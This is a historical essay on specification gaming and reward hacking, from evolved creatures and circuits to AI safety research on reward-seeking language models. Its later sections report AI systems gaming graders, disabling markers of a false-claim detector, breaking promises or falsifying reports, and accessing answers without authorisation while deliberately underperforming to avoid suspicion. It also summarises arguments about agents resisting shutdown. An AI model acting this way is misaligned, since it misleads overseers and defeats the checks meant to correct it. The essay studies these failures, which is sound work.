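The case for saying that the field already understood the problem is a good one. Sims wrote "inevitably" in 1994, and Zaera and colleagues had called bad fitness functions a general difficulty by 1996. Lehman and colleagues later wrote that a divergence between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises them. They invoked Goodhart's law and the similar law named after the social scientist Donald Campbell. (Their collection came out two years after Amodei and colleagues had written about reward hacking, so the wording may owe something to AI safety, but the experience it describes is older.)

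On this view, the researchers treated exploits as routine because exploits were an ordinary part of their work. A run of the obstacle-avoidance experiment took about 40 minutes, so a ruined run wasted little time. The failures were usually obvious to anyone who watched the robot, and a few lines of code fixed most of them. When these fixes were not enough, researchers developed broader methods, such as Jakobi's random variation. Sims would have learned nothing from a general theory of specification gaming that he couldn't learn by looking at his creatures.

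The argument that researchers did not generalise far is that each group took for granted what another found difficult. Jakobi solved much of the simulator problem while assuming that the fitness criterion was right. Nelson and colleagues saw that fitness criteria were the main obstacle, but worried about plateaus and wasted effort. Lehman and Stanley removed the misleading score but still had to trust a separate test of success. The 1999 paper on "fitness function debuggers" came close to connecting these problems, but it relied on an expert to recognise the errors.

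Nearly all the researchers relied on a person to judge whether a result was a success. Jakobi counted a transfer to the real robot as successful if the robot reliably did its task, and he accepted that this judgement would often be "somewhat subjective". For the triangle experiment he wrote an automatic test of success, then checked that it agreed with what he saw. This was sensible, and it worked because anyone can see whether a robot has reached a triangle.

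Inspection would not have worked for every system the field had already built. Watching Ofria's organisms in the test would have revealed nothing, and GenProg's faulty patches stood as published repairs for three years. These cases suggest that researchers could have foreseen exploits that escape inspection. But Ofria could measure his population directly, and the software engineers could write more tests. Neither had to deal with a system whose results no person could judge, and the work on the reality gap, fitness design, deception and bloat did not consider that possibility.

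## Why most of the stories stayed unpublished, and how reliable they are

Most people who know about the falling towers or the Avida organisms that evaded a test learned of them from one article, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Lehman and colleagues released it as a preprint in March 2018 and published it in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. They wanted to preserve stories that researchers had mostly told one another in person. The stories' reliability depends on how and why they were collected.

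### From a lab meeting to an open call

In a June 2018 interview on the podcast *Software Engineering Daily*, Jeff Clune traced the article to lab meetings at Michigan State University, where he had been a doctoral student. People presenting their research would often mention something funny that had happened while they were setting up an experiment. After Clune's supervisor told the Avida story, a lab member named Elizabeth Ostrowski suggested they write such stories down.

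That was about ten years before the article. In the meantime Clune heard similar stories at conferences, including from people who worked on machine learning, and worried that the stories would disappear as researchers left the field. Nobody was checking them either, and he said a listener could not tell whether "the fish has gotten a lot bigger" with each telling.

Clune, Joel Lehman and Dusan Misevic sent a call for anecdotes to digital evolution mailing lists and offered co-authorship to anyone whose story they used. They borrowed this arrangement from Tim Taylor, Massey's co-author, who had organised an earlier article the same way. They received about 90 submissions and chose 27 for the first preprint by Lehman and colleagues and 32 for the journal version. They called the result a "greatest hits" collection.

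### Four kinds of surprise

Lehman and colleagues sorted the anecdotes into four categories. The journal version tells them under 27 headings, some of which cover several stories.

| Category | What happened | Headings |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | Candidates satisfied the score but not the experimenter | 5 |
| Unintended debugging | The search revealed a bug in software or hardware | 6 |
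| Exceeded experimenter expectations | A legitimate solution was better or stranger than expected | 8 |
| Convergence with biology | The result resembled something in nature | 8 |

Fewer than half of the headings therefore concern anything like specification gaming. Even the debugging category includes a case that revealed a bug without exploiting it. The bug had disabled the main motor of a simulated robot arm, but the arm still reached its targets by whipping its elbow round until the whole robot turned. Citing the collection as 32 cases of specification gaming is inaccurate, because it also includes evolved dance music and an evolved table.

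The mixture makes sense because the organisers' main complaint was that biologists dismissed digital evolution as "only a simulation". Researchers in the field had long answered with anecdotes, but word-of-mouth anecdotes convinced few sceptics. An example of parasites evolving unprompted is at least as useful against that objection as an example of a tower falling over.

The organisers also wanted to help people who use evolutionary algorithms, and the journal version adds practical advice that the first preprint lacks. The advice is to look for ways a candidate could exploit a design decision that seems harmless, to watch simulated solutions regularly, and to read published articles critically, because authors leave out the messy process that led to the final result.

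### Why the stories were missing from papers

According to the journal version, experienced researchers all know about these surprises, but the phenomenon is "nowhere to be found in the academic literature". Lehman and colleagues give three reasons:

- Many scientists consider surprise too subjective to report.
- The events usually had nothing to do with the research question, or got in its way.
- By convention, authors report their final, successful experiments as if they had done no others, and reviewers often punish those who depart from this.

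Subjectivity doesn't explain much about why the stories stayed unpublished, because an author can describe an exploit without saying how anyone felt about it. Sims did this when he explained why his creatures had to settle before scoring began.

A better explanation is that the stories were irrelevant to the research question, and one of the collection's own stories supports this. Antoine Frénoy and his colleagues were studying simulated organisms that could secrete a substance that helped their neighbours but reduced their own fitness. When the researchers made this reduction larger, most populations soon stopped secreting the substance. A few never did, even when the researchers repeated the experiment many times from the same starting population. In those populations, the genes for secretion often overlapped with genes needed for metabolism, so a mutation that stopped secretion usually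 did serious damage as well.

Frénoy, then a master's student, thought the overlapping genes were probably an uninteresting artefact of the software. At a lab meeting, his colleagues told him that genes overlap in nature too, and the finding became a paper. Misevic, who worked on the paper, told the podcast that the anecdote got into print because they wrote it up as a failed prediction that led to a discovery. Bird and Layzell's radio also got into print because it fitted a research question about how devices acquire new senses.

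The convention of reporting successful experiments also seems to have kept some stories out of research papers, judging by where they did appear. Feldt left the NaN fault out of his 1998 journal article but included it in his thesis. Ofria and Wilke described their guessing organisms in a book chapter, Weimer told the GenProg stories in a keynote, and Sims put his outtakes on video. Those formats leave room for what Misevic called "how things went wrong at month five" of a two-year project.

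The failures were also minor setbacks. Lehman wrote in 2019 that fitness functions for simulated robots often go through many rounds of debugging, and scientists rarely publish their debugging. The lack of published reports is hard to interpret, because people may leave something out either because they think it is trivial or because they assume everyone knows it.

### What was already in print

In the introduction to the same article, Lehman and colleagues say that some such results have been published, and cite four works that appeared between 1999 and 2013, so "nowhere to be found" is not literally true. One is a 1999 geophysics paper by Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues that has the phenomenon in its title, *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers*.

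Sims (1994) warned in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bugs in the simulation. Langdon quotes the warning in the entry for Sims's paper in his genetic programming bibliography. Zaera's group had complained about fitness functions in general by 1996, and Taylor and Massey did so in 2001.

The literature did lack descriptions of many of the incidents themselves.

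| Case | In print at or near the time | First fairly full account in print |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's towers and twitching swimmers | A warning about bugs and a note on falling (1994) | 2018 |
| Schoenauer's piles of rock | An article about the problem (1999) | 1999 |
| Feldt's aircraft brake | A remark that the test environment must be free of errors (1998) | 2002 |
| Layzell's radio | An article about the circuit (2002) | 2002 |
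| Ofria's Avida organisms | The first half of the story, in a magazine (2005) | 2018 |

A newcomer in 2002 could therefore have learned from published papers that evolution exploits bugs and poorly designed scoring, but would have found it much harder to learn what this looked like, or that people in unrelated laboratories kept running into it. Lehman and colleagues' more modest claim, that to their knowledge nobody had published a collection of such anecdotes before, is much easier to accept.

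### How accurate the accounts are

The abstract describes the collection as "fact-checked". This seems to mean that the stories came from the researchers involved, since the article does not mention checking them against old code, logs or notebooks. First-hand accounts are clearly better than hearsay, but they still rely on memory, and Sims, Feldt and Miikkulainen were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier.

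Surviving older documents generally confirm that something went wrong, but some give a different account of how. Feldt co-authored the collection, yet its explanation of his brake fault differs from the one in his thesis, so even someone who was there can evidently misremember a technical detail two decades later.

Some of the accounts are second-hand. Adrian Thompson did not co-write the paper, and his circuit appears as a comparison in someone else's anecdote. That passage exaggerates the circuit's sensitivity to temperature.

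Reports that an exploit was fixed also deserve some suspicion. Lehman and colleagues write that, for GenProg, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviours worked "in all cases" and eventually led to improved programs. Yet when Qi and colleagues strengthened the tests for the defects that GenProg had patched wrongly, GenProg found no correct repairs. The two statements concern different programs, so both may be true. But an amusing story about an exploit tends to end once somebody has found the trick and blocked it, so listeners don't learn whether the method went on to do anything useful.

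The stories have kept changing even after being written down. In the podcast interview, three months after the preprint, the presenter said that Sims's falling creature was supposed to learn a somersault. Clune, a lead author, said that the network that crashed its opponents was playing Connect Four, when the game was tic-tac-toe. Clune's slip is harmless, but the presenter's spoils the example. Sims rewarded speed because he wanted walking, whereas a creature that is supposed to turn over and does so by falling has more or less done its job.

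Lehman and colleagues raise the problem of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once one knows the outcome, and ask readers not to think less of the experimenters for failing to foresee an exploit. In the journal version, they add that experimenters are generally well placed to report their own surprise. That is reasonable for a recent experiment, but a researcher who has known the outcome for 20 years may no longer remember what they had expected.

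By 2018 "reward hacking" was an established term, and a researcher writing up an old anecdote could easily have read the later idea back into it. This gives little reason to doubt that the exploit happened, but more reason to doubt that the researcher originally recognised a general problem. A statement that Sims or Taylor and Massey published at the time is better evidence of such recognition than any recollection.

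### How often it happens

The collection is good evidence that exploits occur in many kinds of system. Its examples come from several countries and include virtual creatures, soft robots, program repair, lens design and video games. The contributors were not entirely independent, since 7 of the preprint's 50 authors gave Michigan State as their affiliation and Clune and Misevic had both trained there. But coincidence within one laboratory cannot explain the whole list.

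The stories don't show how common exploits are, because the organisers chose them for their interest and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. The number of submissions is little help either, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 researchers have each run 100 experiments, for a total of 100,000.

| | If exploits are rare | If exploits are common |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with an exploit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 |
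| Total number of exploits | 100 | 20,000 |
| Share that researchers submit | 90% | 0.45% |
| Submissions | 90 | 90 |

The organisers would receive 90 stories in either case, although exploits are 200 times as common in the second. They therefore cannot tell from the number of submissions which case is true.

It is unclear whether the stories overstate or understate how common exploits are. Choosing vivid cases makes the typical exploit seem more spectacular than it is. But undetected exploits cannot become stories, and Lehman and colleagues suspect that researchers have already forgotten many others.

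Researchers with long experience think exploits are common. Clune called badly chosen rewards "almost a daily occurrence" in his research, and Lehman wrote in 2019 that nearly all practitioners had encountered reward hacking. These impressions deserve some weight, but Clune and Lehman were two of the collection's organisers and had more reason than most to notice and remember such events.

Lehman and colleagues acknowledged the gap and proposed a survey of how often practitioners experience surprise. They also suggested measuring physiological signals while people work and comparing these with what they report. But surprise is a poor proxy for specification gaming. Some surprises are good solutions, and Lehman and colleagues write that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do. A veteran who sees five exploits a year and expects all of them would report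 no surprises. It would be more useful to ask researchers how many runs they did last year, and in how many the best candidate turned out to be useless on inspection.

No such survey seems to have appeared since. A review of genetic algorithms by Vié and colleagues cited the collection itself for the claim that digital evolution exploits misspecified fitness functions. The nearest thing to a systematic count comes from program repair, where Qi and colleagues examined every patch that GenProg had reported in one large experiment. Of the 18 defects with a plausible patch, only 2 had a correct one. That rate has a known denominator, but it applies to one system and one set of bugs.

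### Creativity or a bad specification

Lehman and colleagues use what they call the standard definition of creativity, which requires something to be both original and effective, but they do not say what an exploit must be effective at. GenProg's empty list, for example, was effective at passing the tests but did not sort anything. Nearly every novel exploit is creative if effectiveness means a high score, but if it means achieving what the designer wanted, exploits are excluded and the first category hardly belongs in an article about creativity.

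The ambiguity helped in the argument with biologists. A creature that walks as intended will not impress someone who thinks a simulation can only give back what its programmer put in. Behavior the programmer never wanted is much better evidence against that view, so an engineering failure can be a useful result in biology.

One story in the collection involves a six-legged robot. Antoine Cully, Clune and two colleagues wanted a wide range of gaits, so that the robot could find one that still worked if it was damaged. They had an algorithm search for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground the whole time, which they thought was impossible.

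The algorithm still found a good gait for the robot. Clune recalled that the first author assumed there was a bug and expected to have to repeat weeks of experiments, until he watched the video and saw that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues count this as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations, which it is for a robot with broken feet. The same gait would have been a clear case of specification gaming if the robot had been carrying a camera on its back.

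Not all the organisers drew the same lesson. Misevic said on the podcast that although the examples might sound bad, evolution had usually found a simpler way to do something that the researchers had "overthought". Clune's lesson was that "we don't know how to specify what we want very clearly". Misevic's reading fits the elbow-walking robot but not the empty list, because returning an empty list is simpler than sorting but doesn't do the task. *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers* (2018), on the humour site Improbable Research, gave a less flattering interpretation.

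Attributing these surprises to evolution's creativity also gives evolution too much credit, since repair systems that did not use evolution produced the same kind of bad patch as GenProg. Clune himself said he had come to see such surprises as a property of "optimization in general".

The article's wording changed between the first preprint and the journal version. The category called "selection gone wild" in the preprint became "misspecified fitness functions", and Ofria, who had "won the fight against these clever organisms", now "found a successful fix". The change was not thorough, since the journal version still describes GenProg's users as outwitting evolution's "creative mischief". But the category's new name places the fault in the score rather than in selection, which had worked exactly as designed.

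## What AI safety researchers took from the stories and what they added

By 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had already stated the central worry of AI safety researchers, who did not get it from evolved creatures or circuits. Evolutionary results came into the argument later, mostly as illustrations, and writers got some of the details wrong. Safety researchers then added a common name for the problem, formal definitions, and experiments on how it changes as systems become more capable.

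### Warnings that came before the evidence

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener discussed learning machines, such as a draughts program that had come to beat its own programmer. He imagined a machine that prepared for war by playing war games. He argued that if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice everything its owners care about, even the country's survival. He concluded that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt must make sure its purpose is the one they want. Wiener relied on general reasoning about the speed of machines and on fables such as the sorcerer's apprentice, but his war game fails in the same way as Sims's score for walking, which a tower could earn by falling over.

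In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used the economic theory of rational choice to argue that an agent with almost any goal will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged and gathering resources. He expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop these tendencies unless somebody designed them not to, and gave the example of a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off. His argument does not depend on the evolutionary cases, and it concerns a different danger from specification gaming, because even a correctly specified goal could give an agent reasons to resist interference.

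In the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing about the risks of AI, used the story of the tank-recognising neural network that Jakobi had told in 1997. Researchers in two fields that had little contact were already repeating the same unverified anecdote.

### Retelling the circuits

Yudkowsky founded the discussion forum LessWrong in 2009, and a commenter there soon described Thompson's circuit as a radio, confusing it with Layzell's. Asked for a source, the commenter looked it up and wrote that it "wasn't a radio, but a voice-recognition circuit". This was also wrong, because Thompson's circuit told two steady tones apart. The supporting quotation came from a 1997 magazine article, by way of a website about evolution and creationism. According to the quotation, the circuit had 37 logic gates, five of them unconnected, whereas Thompson had found 32 cells that mattered, including the unconnected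 ones.

Elsewhere on the forum, someone traced the story of Sims's creatures to Hayles's 1999 essay and quoted the passage containing Sims's warning about bugs. So by the early years of LessWrong, people interested in AI risk could read that at least one evolutionary researcher had understood the general point about simulators.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, devoted a page of *Superintelligence* (2014) to the circuits, under the heading "Strange solutions from blind search". He wrote that even simple evolutionary searches sometimes satisfy a formal criterion in a way the user neither expected nor intended. This description is very close to the later definition of specification gaming. He used the observation to argue that a powerful search program could be dangerous even if nobody had built it to act as an agent, because it might find plans its users would not think to rule out.

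His examples were Thompson's circuit, Layzell's radio, and the circuits that depended on an oscilloscope or a soldering iron. He made them sound more capable than they were. He presented the radio as successfully producing the desired oscillation, but Bird and Layzell had reported a weak signal with an unsteady frequency. He also wrote that some circuits sensed whether an oscilloscope was monitoring them. In a book about superintelligence, a circuit that detects observation sounds like an early form of deception, but Layzell's circuits only needed the oscilloscope as a path to earth.

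Bostrom makes his main argument about misspecified goals in another chapter, using invented cases such as an AI that makes people smile by paralysing their faces. He uses the circuits to support the narrower claim that search is unpredictable, and they do support it, even with the details corrected.

### The circuits in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Amodei and colleagues discussed evolutionary research in one sentence. They cited Thompson's work and Bird and Layzell's for the claim that genetic algorithms often produce unexpected but formally correct solutions, and mentioned the circuit that became a radio. They used these examples, along with theoretical work on wireheading and studies of ad placement, to show that the failure occurs in many fields, and concluded that it was probably "a deep and general problem".

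They also said that there was less prior work on wrong objectives than on the other problems in their paper. That may have been true of machine learning. But when they discuss reward hacking, they mention neither Sims nor the previous year's studies of GenProg's patches, in which software engineers had defined and measured a version of the same failure.

Their own contribution was to list general causes. They gave six, and evolutionary researchers had already run into most of them.

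| Cause of reward hacking | What it means | A similar evolutionary case |
|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | The reward covers only what a sensor or test can register | The sorting program that returned an empty list |
| Complicated systems | More code and more available strategies mean more loopholes | Feldt's aircraft brakes |
| Abstract rewards | A learned judge of success has blind spots | Images evolved to fool a neural network |
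| Goodhart's law | A good measure fails once a system optimises it strongly | The piles of rock that satisfied a geological criterion |
| Feedback loops | The measure reinforces itself | No close match |
| Environmental embedding | The agent can alter whatever computes its reward | The GenProg candidate that deleted the answer file |

(The evolved images come from work by Anh Nguyen and colleagues, including Clune, which Lehman discusses.)

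Amodei and colleagues also listed ten possible remedies and noted weaknesses in several, and some of the evolutionary cases bear on these proposals. One was to cap the reward, though they noted that a cap would not stop a robot from closing its eyes. GenProg's score already had a maximum, and broken programs reached it by passing every test. Another was to combine several rewards, though they warned that one bad behaviour might satisfy them all. Smith and colleagues had found that voting among patches barely helped when the patches came from the same poor tests. A third was to set trip wires, deliberate weaknesses that raise an alarm when an agent exploits them, though Amodei and colleagues worried that a capable agent would recognise them. Ofria's organisms had got past a test without recognising that it was one.

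Amodei and colleagues conceded that in the simple systems of 2016, developers could often correct such problems during development without much harm. Evolutionary researchers had handled exploits this way for twenty years. Unlike them, Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, and thought that an agent that had found an easy source of reward would tend to keep exploiting it.

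### Krakovna's list

Victoria Krakovna's list made the evolutionary cases widely known in AI safety. It had 30 examples when she posted it in April 2018, and two years later it had about 60. She took most of the early ones from other people's collections, including those of Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan, and Lehman and colleagues. Branwen had added his collection to an essay on the tank story to give people who wanted to make the same point better-attested examples. Krakovna put the examples into one format, checked that each fitted the definition, and invited submissions through a form. She estimated that the list took her about ten hours.

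She thought the number of examples mattered. People who hear about one exploit tend to reply that the designer could simply close that loophole, but this reply sounds much weaker against fifty exploits, because each loophole is obvious only afterwards. Readers said they used the list mainly in conversation, where they had previously relied on made-up examples.

These collections are good evidence against the view that careful designers can avoid the problem, because their contributors include experienced people and the mistakes have little in common. But the list, like the collection by Lehman and colleagues, leaves out the experiments that went well, so its growth is not evidence that exploits are becoming more frequent.

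Krakovna also used the cases to distinguish reward gaming, in which the designer writes the wrong reward, from reward tampering, in which the program that computes the reward has a flaw or the agent can interfere with it. She said there were not yet any real examples of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, probably because existing agents were not capable enough. The GenProg candidate that deleted the file of correct answers comes close, because it changed what the test compared its output with, although it did so through a random edit.

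In their 2020 article, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind used newer examples, such as a racing boat that circled to collect points instead of finishing the course. They set out three challenges: expressing the human idea of a task in a reward function, avoiding false assumptions about the task's setting, and preventing agents from tampering with the reward.

| Text | Evolutionary cases it uses |
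|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | None |
| Omohundro, 2008 | None of the creatures or circuits |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Circuits by Thompson and Layzell, on about a page |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | The same researchers' circuits, in one sentence |
| Krakovna's list, 2018 | Many, partly from Lehman and colleagues |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2020 | None of the 1990s cases in the main text, which points to the list |

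The theoretical argument did not depend on the evolutionary stories, and the 2016 paper used them in only one sentence. Without the stories, the list would have been much shorter, and people explaining the problem would have had fewer real examples.

### A definition that almost every proxy fails

Joar Skalse and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They compare two reward functions: the true one, which expresses what the designer wants, and a proxy, which the system receives. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one:

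proxy(*B*) > proxy(*A*), while true(*B*) < true(*A*).

Whether a score is hackable depends on what the system can do. The office-cleaning robot from the start of this history has a hackable score because a controller that tips over a bin can outscore the perfect cleaner while leaving the office dirtier. If the robot could not tip over bins, the same score would be unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that unhackable proxies are extremely rare when a system can choose any policy, including randomised ones. To be unhackable, a proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards treats every policy as equally good. A proxy that gives a robot one point for each hour of sweeping or tidying doesn't meet this condition if the robot's owner values an hour of tidying twice as much as an hour of sweeping.

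| Sweeping | Tidying | Robot's score | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 2 hours | 5 | 7 |
| 4.5 hours | 1 hour | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The score is sensible, since more of either activity raises both the score and the value to the owner. But the second plan earns more points than the first and is worth less to the owner. This happens whenever the proxy weighs two activities even slightly differently from the owner, because the robot can always trade a little of one for a little more of the other. Useful proxies that can't be hacked exist when the robot can choose only among a limited number of policies.

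The theorem explains why patching a score, as Taylor and Massey kept doing, seldom produces a perfect one. But it also counts disagreements between the score and the intended goal that are too small for anyone to call hacks, and it does not predict whether training will find them. The formal definition does not distinguish a robot that sweeps slightly too much from one that tips over bins, whereas Krakovna reserved the term "specification gaming" in her list for clear hacks.

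### Do stronger optimisers exploit more?

Krakovna and colleagues had argued that a slightly wrong specification can be harmless until the learning algorithm is good enough to find an intricate solution that exploits it. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built nine flawed rewards across four tasks: controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, managing blood glucose and playing a video game. They then made the agents more capable, for example by using larger networks, training them longer or giving them finer control over their actions, and measured both the flawed reward and the true one.

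More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a motorway, and the reward was average speed instead of travel time. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to hold cars back on the slip road so that the motorway traffic kept moving fast.

Some invented numbers show why this pays. Ten cars are on the motorway and two on the slip road. If the two merge, all twelve slow to 15 metres per second, and the average is 15. If they wait, ten cars travel at 25 and two at zero:

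(10 × 25 + 2 × 0) ÷ 12 ≈ 20.8 metres per second.

The average rises by more than a third, although two drivers never get anywhere.

In some tasks, the true reward improved with capability up to a point and then fell sharply, so results from weaker agents did not predict the drop. Evolutionary researchers had plenty of relevant experience, but none of the researchers discussed here had run this experiment. Sims had no reason to check whether a better algorithm would produce taller towers, because he wanted creatures that walked and had found a way to stop them from falling.

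The study shows that improving the optimiser can make the outcome worse when the designer has specified the reward badly. It cannot show how often real designers make such errors, because the tasks were simulations and the researchers wrote the flawed rewards themselves.

### Models that consider their grader

Some language models appear to represent the process that scores them, which goes beyond anything in the evolutionary cases. An evolved circuit, for example, has no representation of its score. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, where unintended actions lead to high reward, from reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what would lead to high reward and acts on the answer. By these definitions, the circling boat, the towers, the brakes and the Avida organisms all hacked their reward without seeking it. A model can also seek reward without hacking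 it, for example if it could cheat on a programming test but holds back because a grader would probably notice.

Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a model that aims to please its grader behaves the same as one that aims to help its users, as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by changing a model's beliefs. Two copies of one model were trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that graders prefer one style of code and users prefer the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then writes in the style it learned that graders prefer, the model is following the grader and not the user.

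Telling the model only about the grader had not worked. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want that style too. Using two authorities that wanted different things removed this ambiguity. The researchers preferred training documents to a statement in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test.

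To measure the effect they took the rate at which each copy used a given style, *r*₁ when the grader preferred it and *r*₂ when the grader preferred the alternative, and computed

gap = log(*r*₁ / (1 − *r*₁)) − log(*r*₂ / (1 − *r*₂)).

A positive gap means the model's behavior favors the grader. The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority, and it mostly identified the right authority. The exception was the model trained to please users, whose results slightly favored the grader in three of the four tests.

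They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well, and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the opposite. The table shows the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

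| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

(The gaps here are calculated from the percentages using the formula above.) A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests also followed the grader more. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one such model, and from 2 to 15 for another.

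The trend was weaker and less consistent in two of the four main coding tests. Later models might also have absorbed the documents better, though Højmark and colleagues checked this explanation and thought it insufficient. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji reported that an attempt to repeat the measurement on Olmo 3, an open model with published training stages, did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this result does not refute the finding for o3, but it is evidence against assuming that this kind of training always produces reward-seekers.

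Evolutionary researchers such as Feldt and Krčah caught exploits because the scores were too good. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that one of its Claude Mythos models gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious". Implausibly high scores are a less reliable warning if a model can anticipate who will read them.

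### Evolutionary theory comes back

Researchers who study why such habits spread during training have turned to population genetics. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average level of any trait changes under selection. If offspring inherit the trait unchanged,

change in average trait = covariance of fitness and trait ÷ average fitness.

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at a task show some habit, and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.9, while the others earn 0.6. The average reward is 0.66. If attempts reproduced in proportion to their reward, the next round would contain

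(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ 0.66 ≈ 27%

of attempts with the habit. Price's equation gives the same increase: the covariance is 0.048, and 0.048 ÷ 0.66 is about 7 percentage points.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a test of this equation on small language models. The researchers created a trait that did not affect the reward but tended to accompany good answers, then varied how common it was and how strongly it correlated with quality. The equation matched the trait's rise very closely. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread, however useful it would have been. Geneticists use "hitchhiking" for a gene that spreads because it sits near a useful one, and the padding in bloated genetic programs spread in a loosely similar way.

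In December 2026, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a joint project between Apollo Research and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a broader framework. The framework is meant to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test claims they had previously argued about in words.

*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A simple calculation shows why this might happen. If training reinforces successful behaviour 1,000 times on a single task, a trick specific to that task and a general habit of working out what the grader wants could each receive all 1,000 reinforcements. If the reinforcements are spread over 100 tasks, each specific trick gets about 10, while the general habit can still get all 1,000. In the paper's toy model, enough variety made reward-seeking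 dominate by the end of training even when it was very rare at the start.

If this holds for large models, it complicates a useful idea from evolutionary robotics. Jakobi varied every feature of his simulator that a controller should not rely on, so that exploiting those features would not reliably raise its score. A language model's training tasks may vary in every other way, but a grader scores them all. More variety would then remove narrow exploits but leave reward-seeking, which works on every task. Højmark and colleagues also doubt that a wider range of training tasks would be enough, because a competent reward-seeker can score as well as a model that does what its developers intend.

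### Reporting an exploit before and after the term caught on

Researchers also returned to evolutionary algorithms, first for video games and then in combination with language models, and the algorithms again found exploits. In early 2018 Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter used a simple one to play Atari games, and in Q\*bert it found an apparently unknown bug that let it collect points almost without limit. The term "reward hacking" had been in print for well over a year, but their article, *Back to Basics*, is about comparing algorithms. Its abstract says that on some games such methods "learn to exploit the environment and perform much better". That was a reasonable description for a benchmark of search ability, and Krakovna and colleagues later agreed that a loophole doesn't matter in that setting, although Krakovna's list includes the same bug as a failure.

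Reports of specification gaming had changed by 2025. In February of that year, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics processors, and reported some very large speed-ups. Outside readers soon found that some of the results were false. The company acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let programs avoid the check for correct answers. The company called this reward hacking, strengthened the tests and began revising its claims.

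The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia presented that May, keeps a growing collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The researchers noticed that an agent sometimes claimed to have run tests when it had not, and they scored agents on whether these false claims stopped. One agent got a perfect score by disabling the markers that their detector for false claims relied on. The researchers, including Clune, who had helped organise the 2018 collection, described this as the system hacking its objective and discussed it as a safety problem.

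Later that year Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner published *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which describes how they tried AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with language models, on 67 mathematical problems. The system was good at finding weaknesses in the programs that checked its answers, including places where a calculation was only approximate, and they sometimes had to work hard to build a checker it could not exploit. Sims had written in 1994 that evolution would exploit rounding errors. The mathematicians described the problem when explaining how to use the tool, whereas Feldt had left his brake fault out of his journal article.

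The exploits and repairs are of familiar types, and the repairs mostly involve fixing the checker. The reporting has changed more. Authors now expect readers to know what reward hacking is and to be interested in it. But Sakana AI still published false speed-ups in 2025, even though the problem had a shared name by then, much as GenProg's team had published faulty patches in 2012. Outsiders caught both errors because the teams had released enough material to check. This took days for Sakana AI and about three years for GenProg, though the difference probably had as much to do with interest in the system as with familiarity with reward hacking.

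### What would have happened without AI safety

Other fields might have posed the research problem anyway. Software engineers did so for program repair by 2015, and AI researchers had come close much earlier. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that invented rules of thumb and rated them by the discoveries they led to. One new rule soon reached nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the credits. He reported that this general type of cheating was hard to prevent, and in response he protected part of the program from modification. No research on the general failure seems to have followed.

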